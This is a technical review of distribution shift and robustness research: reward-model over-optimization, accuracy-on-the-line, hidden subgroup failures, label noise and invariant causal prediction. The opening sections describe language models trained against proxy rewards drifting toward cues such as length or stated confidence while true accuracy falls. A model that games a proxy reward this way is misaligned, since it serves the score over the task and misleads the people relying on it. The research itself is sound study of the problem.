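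Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called over-optimization, in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the gold score. It rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's), the gold score followed

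best-of-*n*: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Length can also fail as a cue because making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative, even though informative answers tend to be long. Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in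 the true reward, so more optimization still helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. Penalizing KL divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping early. The experiment left out one source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so dropping it isn't enough to avoid over-optimization.

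### Results since 2025

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by about 40% over that range. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (for the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root). Under either formula, collecting far more comparisons allows only slightly more optimization.

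The true reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it ranks them correctly. It also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to what optimization favours.

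In a recent legal example, accuracy seems to have fallen from the start of training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 new cases. The answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average, but accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. In a smaller check during training, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose.

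An obvious repair is to penalize the cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a language model with 3 billion parameters. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They conclude that optimization had moved from length to another cue, confidence. The penalty clearly caused the loss of accuracy, though shorter answers might also have hurt accuracy directly.

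Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether such a repair worked, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. A language model optimized against the repaired reward writes answers that differ from those in the set, so the same scores could accompany a successful repair or a shift to another cue. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that penalized the exaggerated features, and their disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. That drop alone cannot show that a language model optimized against the repaired reward would write better answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the repaired reward and then measuring accuracy and several cues in the new answers.

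Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model on them, much as a lender might retrain on applicants who have responded to its last model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into *k* rounds adds β × d × ln *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues similarly found in practice that retraining slowed over-optimization but each further round helped less.

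## Whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

We can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a repaired reward model will work, but for ordinary classifiers, scores on old data seem to predict performance on new data much better. In many image datasets, the models with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments (in-distribution accuracy) also have the highest accuracy on data from a different environment (out-of-distribution accuracy). In the two-cue example, however, the predictor that does better in training does worse in deployment. If such reversals were common, the pattern in the image datasets would be hard to explain.

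### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from older methods such as random forests to large neural networks. They trained many models on one dataset, then tested each on held-out data from that dataset and on a second dataset with the same labels. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a straight line for most pairs of datasets. This line differed from the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so a model could lose a good deal of accuracy on the second dataset and the loss would still be predictable from its accuracy on the first.

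The line is much straighter on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relation is then

probit(accuracy after) = slope × probit(accuracy before) + offset

With an invented slope of 0.7 and no offset, it gives these accuracies:

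| Accuracy before | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 68.2% |
| 85% | 1.04 | 0.73 | 76.6% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% |

When accuracy before the shift is already high, a small gain in it goes with a larger gain after the shift. An increase from 95% to 99% before the shift corresponds to an increase of 7.3 points in the new environment.

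Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line explains.

| Training data → new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a re-creation of the same dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → a re-creation of the same dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 → 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
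| Wildlife cameras → other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras → other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it, and rarely off that line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some of these shifts one could predict the accuracy after the shift of any model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) to within one percentage point. Older theory only bounded the gap between the two accuracies. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to how often two models agree, which can be measured without labels. However, *ODP Bench* (2025) reports that most current methods for predicting accuracy after a shift generally fail on natural shifts.

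Under some shifts, there is no such linear relation. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

They offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α, multiplies the clouds' width by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. The accuracies of any linear classifiers fixed before the shift then fall near a line with slope α/γ. The random movement hardly matters because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a classifier uses.

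A spurious cue violates this assumption. When colour reverses, the centres move along a direction the classifier relies on heavily. Miller and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy before and after a shift can become strongly nonlinear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A change in environment can have the same effect without an adversary.

### Accuracy above the line

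If the line holds, a method that raises accuracy after a shift may only have produced a better model of the ordinary kind. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defines effective robustness as

accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts from accuracy before it

In the invented example, a model with 85% before and 80% after has an effective robustness of 3.4 points.

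A useless change can score well on this measure. In a two-class task, replacing half the answers of the model with 95% accuracy before the shift and 87.5% after it with coin flips lowers those accuracies to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% after the shift for a model that starts at 72.5%, so the coin flips give the model about 2.5 points of effective robustness while making it almost 19 points less accurate after the shift. For this reason, the study also defines relative robustness, the amount by which an intervention changes accuracy after the shift. None of its 204 models had large values of both effective and relative robustness.

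### What the line implies about spurious cues

On the benchmarks in these plots, the models that are best before a shift are usually better after it too. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious cues must be rare in practice, because if models often gained accuracy from cues that later failed, the best models before a shift should be worse after it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe and dispute this inference. Miller and colleagues had been more cautious, writing that a developer could choose the model with the best held-out accuracy if the relation between accuracy before and after a shift held for the shifts that mattered. They asked for more research on when it does. The benchmarks also gave little reason to prefer special methods, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020),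 in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best of them.

The two-cue example shows a gap in the argument. Consider three predictors that differ only in what they do when the cues disagree: one follows shape, one picks a cue at random, and one follows colour. In training they are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, but their accuracy in deployment depends on colour's validity there.

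| Colour's validity in deployment | Follows shape | Picks at random | Follows colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

Each predictor relies on colour to the same extent in every row. In the second row, colour is less reliable and the predictor that uses it most has lost five points, but the ranking from training still holds. Someone who saw only this row would conclude that the best predictor in training is also the best in deployment. The ranking reverses only below the break-even point of 75%.

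*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives a general condition under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious cues, and shows that the line disappears when the condition holds. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words. The correlation between the non-causal cue and the outcome must reverse in the new environment, or the cue's signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The last row of the table is a reversal, and the fourth is a weakening, because colour still indicates the correct outcome 60% of the time.

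Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its new data contain no shift of this kind. Their audit of leading benchmarks found that most still show accuracy on the line. On such a benchmark, a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well, so a high score doesn't show that it would do well if a cue failed. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the chest tube on X-rays of collapsed lungs as an example of a cue that a proper test should include. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, and prioritizing datasets that don't show accuracy on the line.

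The absence of a line relating accuracy before and after a shift is, on its own, poor evidence of a spurious cue. Added noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 even though no cue had been reversed. The audit's main result also has two possible explanations. Researchers may have built tests that miss the problem. But several of the benchmarks come from real satellites and wildlife cameras, and the cues in such data may seldom fail badly enough to change the ranking of models. The benchmarks aren't a random sample of the shifts that deployed systems meet, so the audit doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that a line on benchmarks is not enough to conclude that spurious cues rarely do harm.

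### Failures that the average hides

A benchmark could also contain the harmful shift and still show a rising line, if a cue failed for some of the new cases and kept working for the rest. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the training environments and record each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Run every model on every example from the new environment. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each example, writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
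3. Choose how many examples to keep, and search for the set of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Calculate the correlation again for models that had no part in the search.

An invented case with three models and six examples shows what the search is after.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Examples 1 to 6 | Accuracy on all six | Accuracy on 5 and 6 |
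|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 33% | 100% |
| Model B | 80% | 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 67% | 0% |

Over all six examples the better models do better. On examples 5 and 6 the order reverses.

With thousands of examples nobody could try every subset. OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

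correlation + λ × (number wanted − sum of the weights)²

where λ sets the penalty for keeping too many examples or too few. The accuracies are on the probit scale.

One test used Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Models were trained on photographs from three locations and tested on 6,122 from a fourth. The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.89 across all 6,122 photographs, but −0.77 on a selected 1,000. The photographs left out tended to look like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight, while those selected included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

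The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all of these images, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. For 55,000 selected images, 77% of the total, the paper's main figure gives a correlation of −0.60, but its detailed results give −0.46. The detailed results also give −0.83 for 50,000 images, so the correlation is clearly negative at that size. Since better models did worse on those 50,000 images, the overall positive correlation must have come from the remaining 30%.

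Salaudeen and colleagues searched for examples that show the effect, and in any large matrix some columns will run against the trend by luck, so the effect they reported could be due to chance. Their main answer is the fourth step, in which they used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. A chance pattern in the first group of models should not carry over to the others. They also compared each selected set with a random set of the same size, and with the examples that models most often got wrong.

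| New data | All | Number selected | Selected | Selected, by rank | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 20,000 (28%) | −0.97 | −0.91 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
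| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |

Random sets kept the original correlation, so the size of the set does not explain the reversal. The difficulty of the examples does not explain it either, at least for the larger sets. On 20,000 X-rays, the correlation was close to zero for the hardest images and almost perfectly negative for the selected ones. The comparison with hard examples is less informative for very small sets, where the correlation was often exactly zero, presumably because every model got every example wrong.

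The rank correlations are more troubling. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions do not change when they use it. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the sign changes for the tissue images from hospital 5, and little of the relation remains for the 1,000 wildlife photographs. A few unusual models probably produced much of the effect in those two cases.

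Models can also share weaknesses because they share a design, so the held-out models could be less independent than they look. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, keeping whole families of architectures apart. For the X-rays this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

The final calculation uses held-out models but the same examples as the search, so it does not test whether the result extends to new examples. OODSelect finds a group among X-rays that already have labels, but it provides no rule for telling whether a new patient belongs to that group. Where records describe the patients, the differences between the group and the whole set are modest. For instance, an unusual finding on the lining of the lungs appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole set. Captions written by AI models revealed no consistent difference between the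 selected photographs and the rest.

The search also didn't identify a cue. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, since a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. They could hardly account for 70% of a hospital's X-rays, but they might account for part of a selection of 1,000 photographs. There is good evidence that an average can hide large groups of cases on which better models do worse. Spurious cues are a plausible explanation, but the method doesn't test it directly.

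A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, better models tend to do slightly worse, but this doesn't mean the best model does worst. The preprint's abstract calls the usual positive correlation "often an artifact" of pooling unlike examples, while the conference version has "can be an artifact". The second wording fits the evidence better, because in PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower was only 6% of the new data.

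Salaudeen and colleagues mention another view, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds on average in the new environment. The two views differ on what counts as an environment. A hospital manager may care about the average over all patients, but that average is of little use to a patient in the group where the cue fails.

### How label noise can reverse the line

In the work described so far, the reversed relation appeared only in selected examples. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced it on whole test sets by adding wrong labels to the training data.

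One experiment trained small networks on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class than the training images. When few training labels were wrong, accuracy before and after the shift rose together. When many were wrong, models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it.

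They repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region correlated with the type of object. At a label noise rate of 50%, accuracy before the shift was inversely related to accuracy after it among models that had fitted every label. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the models had not fitted them all. In these datasets, the reversal required both wrong labels and a spurious correlation.

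The reason is that no relevant cue explains a wrong label. To fit it, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the class. Each gets a small weight, which does little harm while the details vary as they did in training. A shift can move many of them in the same direction at once. Suppose a correctly classified item has a score of at most 1, the model gives a weight of 0.1 to each of *k* irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 against the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average drop in the score is 0.05 × *k*. For normally distributed shifts, the bound that Sanyal and colleagues prove becomes

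chance of an error ≥ 1 − e^(−*k* × (0.05 − 1/*k*)² / 0.02)

for *k* above 20. With 40 such features the chance of an error is at least 71%, and with 100 it is above 99.9%.

When some training labels are wrong, more data can lower accuracy after a shift. If the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, and the model needs more irrelevant features to fit them. In simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy before the shift and lowered it afterwards. A developer who measured accuracy only on held-out data from before the shift would miss this drop.

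### What broad pretraining changes

All of this concerns models trained mainly on data for one task. Developers now usually start with a model already trained on a much larger and more varied dataset (pretraining), then either train it further on the task (fine-tuning) or use it as it is (zero-shot prediction).

The two-cue example suggests why variety could help. Suppose half the training items come from the original environments, where colour is right 85% of the time, and half from environments where it is right 50% of the time. In the pooled data colour is right 67.5% of the time, less often than shape, so ERM follows shape whenever the cues disagree. The predictor is then right 75% of the time everywhere, including after colour reverses, though its accuracy in the original environments is ten points lower than before. If someone then fine-tuned it for long enough on the original items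 alone, it would go back to following colour and would again fail when colour reverses.

Early results with real models were mixed. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On the re-created CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, these networks were more accurate both before and after the shift, but they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch and so gained no effective robustness. On wildlife photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining made a difference there because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, unlike a fixed camera, and that such variety helps less with satellite images because they are all taken from directly above.

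Zero-shot prediction moved networks further from the line. ImageNet's classes include those of CIFAR-10, so Miller and colleagues could run ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training on them. The accuracy of these networks still dropped between the original test set and the re-created one, but by less than usual. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on the original dataset and partly from the new pictures being harder for these methods, though not for people, who do about equally well on both sets.

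CLIP became the best-known case for broad pretraining. It learns from images paired with text, and a user can turn it into a classifier by describing the classes in words. Miller and colleagues cite it as a sign that pretraining is a promising way to make models robust. But in their own CIFAR-10 test, the two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line and below the zero-shot ImageNet networks. CLIP was closer to the line with a trained final layer than when used zero-shot. They also describe a concurrent study in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on, as the two-cue arithmetic would suggest.

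Training data that overlap with the test data could produce the same scores as varied training data. If half the training items in the example had come from the deployment environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, colour's pooled validity would be 47.5%. ERM would again follow shape and be right 75% of the time in deployment, but the deployment environment would no longer be new to it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that datasets collected from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may include those a test was meant to hold back. Tests from the ImageNet period used styles of image that were absent from the training data, such as drawings when a model had seen only photographs, but few styles are absent from the web.

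The same difficulty affects the 2025 test of vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Salaudeen and colleagues ran these models zero-shot on the examples OODSelect had picked, and the reversal disappeared. Across five datasets, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, with 0.94 for the chest X-rays. This is some evidence that wrong labels did not cause the earlier reversal, because they should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call the result evidence of robustness. Both sets may have been equally new to these models, which would leave no shift to measure, or the models may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public. The language models used in the original search were no newer than BERT, GPT-2 and their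 contemporaries, so the selected comments are cases that older models got wrong. A current system may fail on different cases, and finding them would require a new search with similar models.

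## Using only cues whose link to the outcome is stable

A designer can also keep the same training data and restrict the model to cues whose link to the outcome should survive a shift. A set of cues is invariant if the outcome has the same distribution given those cues in every environment under consideration. In the two-cue example, shape alone is an invariant cue set because it predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour alone is not invariant, and neither is the combination of shape and colour.

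### The worst-case argument

Most of this research starts from the idea that an outcome's direct causes form an invariant set. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, put the argument into equations before testing it on real data. In words, its premises are:

1. The process that produces the outcome from its causes is the same in every environment.
2. The data include all of those causes.
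3. The designer knows which cues are the causes, or can find out because the training environments differ enough to expose the unstable cues.
4. The cues can change in any way and by any amount.

If all of this holds, the predictor that uses only the causes has the lowest worst-case error. Suppose a predictor gives a weight of *b* to a cue that doesn't cause the outcome. In some possible environment, something sets that cue to an enormous value *M* without affecting the outcome, which adds roughly *b*² × *M*² to the squared error. Because *M* can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, unless *b* is zero. A predictor that uses the causes correctly has the same error in every environment, which comes from the part of the outcome that the causes don't determine.

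Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with one cause and one effect of the outcome. The cause X₁ has variance σ², the outcome is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the effect X₂ is the outcome plus noise of variance 1. In an environment where σ² is 10, least squares gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91. In one where σ² is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If X₁ is the only cue, least squares gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If something then sets X₂ to a million regardless of the outcome, the two-cue predictor from the first environment is wrong by about 900,000, while the predictor that uses only X₁ does as well as before.

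Using X₁ alone protects against the worst case but gives larger errors in the ordinary case. Where σ² is 10, the average squared error is 10 with X₁ alone and 0.91 with both cues.

### Invariant causal prediction

Designers seldom know the causes of an outcome. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, looks for them by comparing environments. It relies on an assumption that Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, state plainly: a change of environment may alter the cues, but it may not act on the outcome directly. The procedure is as follows:

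1. List every subset of the cues, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a predictor on the pooled training data.
3. Test whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment, and reject the subset if they differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Keep only the cues that appear in every accepted subset.

If the assumptions hold, the full set of causes will pass the test, apart from a small probability of error that the user chooses, such as 5%. Any cue that appears in every accepted subset must then be one of the causes. The procedure therefore seldom names a false cause, but it can miss true ones, as it does in the two-cue example:

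| Cues in the subset | Colour right 80% of the time | Colour right 90% of the time | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half the items are +1 | Half the items are +1 | Yes |
| Shape | Shape is right 75% of the time | Shape is right 75% of the time | Yes |
| Colour | Colour is right 80% of the time | Colour is right 90% of the time | No |
| Both | When both indicate +1, 92% of items are +1 | When both indicate +1, 96% of items are +1 | No |

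The empty subset and the subset with shape have no cue in common, so ICP returns no cues. If shape instead indicated +1 for 50% of the items in one environment and 70% in the other, then 50% of the items would be +1 in the first and 60% in the second. The empty subset would fail the test, and ICP would return shape. Someone who wanted a good predictor more than a reliable list of causes could use the accepted subset with the lowest error, which is shape in both cases.

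In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, ICP was similarly cautious and rejected most cues as causes. It is also slow, because each extra cue doubles the number of subsets it must test. Four cues have 16 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Godon and colleagues avoid testing every subset when the model is a list of yes-or-no rules that must all be satisfied. Their algorithm adds one rule at a time and skips any rule that makes the outcome depend on the environment.

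### Invariant risk minimization

Subsets of cues make sense for a table, but no single pixel in a photograph causes its label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test, therefore learns its own features. It looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. Write Φ for the function that computes the features, *w* for the classifier that uses them, and R_e for the average loss in environment *e*:

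minimize over Φ and *w*: Σ over *e*: R_e(*w* applied to Φ)

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower loss than *w*

This is hard to solve because checking each constraint means solving another optimization problem. The practical version lets Φ make the prediction itself, reduces *w* to a single number that multiplies it, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

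minimize over Φ: Σ over *e*: [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

The slope shows whether making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. A larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance and less on training accuracy.

In the two-cue example, with half the squared difference as the loss, empirical risk minimization (ERM) learns weights of 0.29 for shape and 0.60 for colour. The slope is then +0.042 in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, which means the predictions there are slightly too strong, and −0.042 where colour is right 90% of the time. A predictor that uses only shape, with a weight of 0.5, has a slope of zero in both environments. But the penalty on the ERM predictor is so small that the shape-only predictor scores better on the whole objective only when λ exceeds about 87.

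On Colored MNIST itself, the results were as follows.

| Predictor | Training environments | After colour reverses |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised accuracy after the reversal by about 50. No one had to specify colour as the cue to avoid. But Colored MNIST is an unusually favourable test of the method, because colour's validity differs between the training environments and then reverses.

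The slope can also be zero for a predictor that uses an unstable cue. In the version of the example in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour 75% or 80%, two predictors have a slope of zero in both training environments. One puts a weight of 0.8 on shape alone, and the other puts 0.625 on shape and 0.33 on colour. The predictor that uses colour has the lower training loss (0.16 against 0.18), so minimising the practical objective favours it. If colour is then right only 20% of the time, that predictor's loss rises to 0.35, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape-only predictor. The full version of IRM would reject the predictor that uses colour, because a more flexible classifier could improve on it differently in each environment.

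### Changed mechanisms, too few environments and limited shifts

A predictor limited to true causes could still fail, because the process that produces the outcome can change. For example, household income affects whether a family receives food stamps, but *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that American states have different eligibility rules. The same family could qualify in one state and not in another.

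The training environments may also be too similar. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, IRM's penalty would be zero for the ERM predictor, and no comparison between the environments could show that colour was less reliable than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a designer can't create the necessary differences by splitting one dataset at random, since both halves would have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

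For linear predictors, their guarantee requires at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* suitably different environments, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the number of independent features that IRM keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, it requires at least 100 environments. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. They could not prove an equivalent for nonlinear predictors. According to Nastl and Hardt, later work by Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failure cases of IRM, including too few environments.

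Shifts may also be limited in size. Shape is the safer choice if colour's validity could drop to any level, but if it could never drop below the break-even point of 75%, following colour would be at least as accurate as following shape, even in the worst case.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets the designer choose a position between these extremes. When the environments serve as its "anchors", it looks for the linear predictor that minimizes

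variance of the errors within environments + γ × average of (mean error in each environment)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on removing errors that differ from one environment to another, which protects against larger shifts of the kind seen in training but reduces accuracy when shifts are small. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites the method among the work showing that other predictors can outperform one restricted to causes when shifts are limited. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal cues gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

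### Tests against ordinary training

How often the premises hold in practice has to be tested, and the results have mostly favoured ERM. IRM and a related method called REx were among the special methods that did not consistently beat ERM on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's image benchmark. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data.

Nastl and Hardt tested the choice of cues directly. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift, and sorted each task's cues using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a cue causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the cue. A larger group, the arguably causal cues, also included those that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and are affected by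 it.

For diabetes, the causal cues were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people who learn that they have diabetes often change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal, since diabetes makes them more likely. The sizes of the groups varied greatly between tasks:

| Outcome | All cues | Arguably causal | Causal |
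|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Lead in children's blood | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They tuned each learning method over 50 trials for each group of cues and chose the models by their accuracy on validation data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the best predictor using every cue was at least as accurate as the best using only causal cues, both before and after the shift, allowing for sampling error. Its accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal predictor. Where they had identified anticausal cues, adding them to the causal cues improved accuracy after the shift.

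IRM and REx require at least two training environments, which only eight tasks had. On those tasks, they typically did about as well as ordinary methods restricted to causal or arguably causal cues. ICP and other algorithms for discovering causes either failed to run or chose cues no better than the researchers' own.

Reddy and colleagues used the same groups of cues in their own experiments on TableShift datasets. The table gives average accuracy before and after the shift for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

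| Cues | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% → 69.9% | 80.5% → 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% → 76.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% → 77.0% | 83.6% → 73.3% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal cues. Adding the rest raised XGBoost's accuracy after the shift by only 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes than for using every available cue. IRM with all cues fell from 71.2% to 64.9%, but that figure is an average over five random settings instead of the best one, so it probably understates what IRM can do.

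Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory and contradict only the assumption that its conditions hold in such data. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between the causal and all-cue predictors. Many cues labelled causal had the least stable links to the outcome, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public health insurance. Many cues labelled non-causal had hardly shifted. Either the labels were wrong or unobserved causes had disturbed the links, and in both cases the causal predictor had lost the protection that the theory guarantees.

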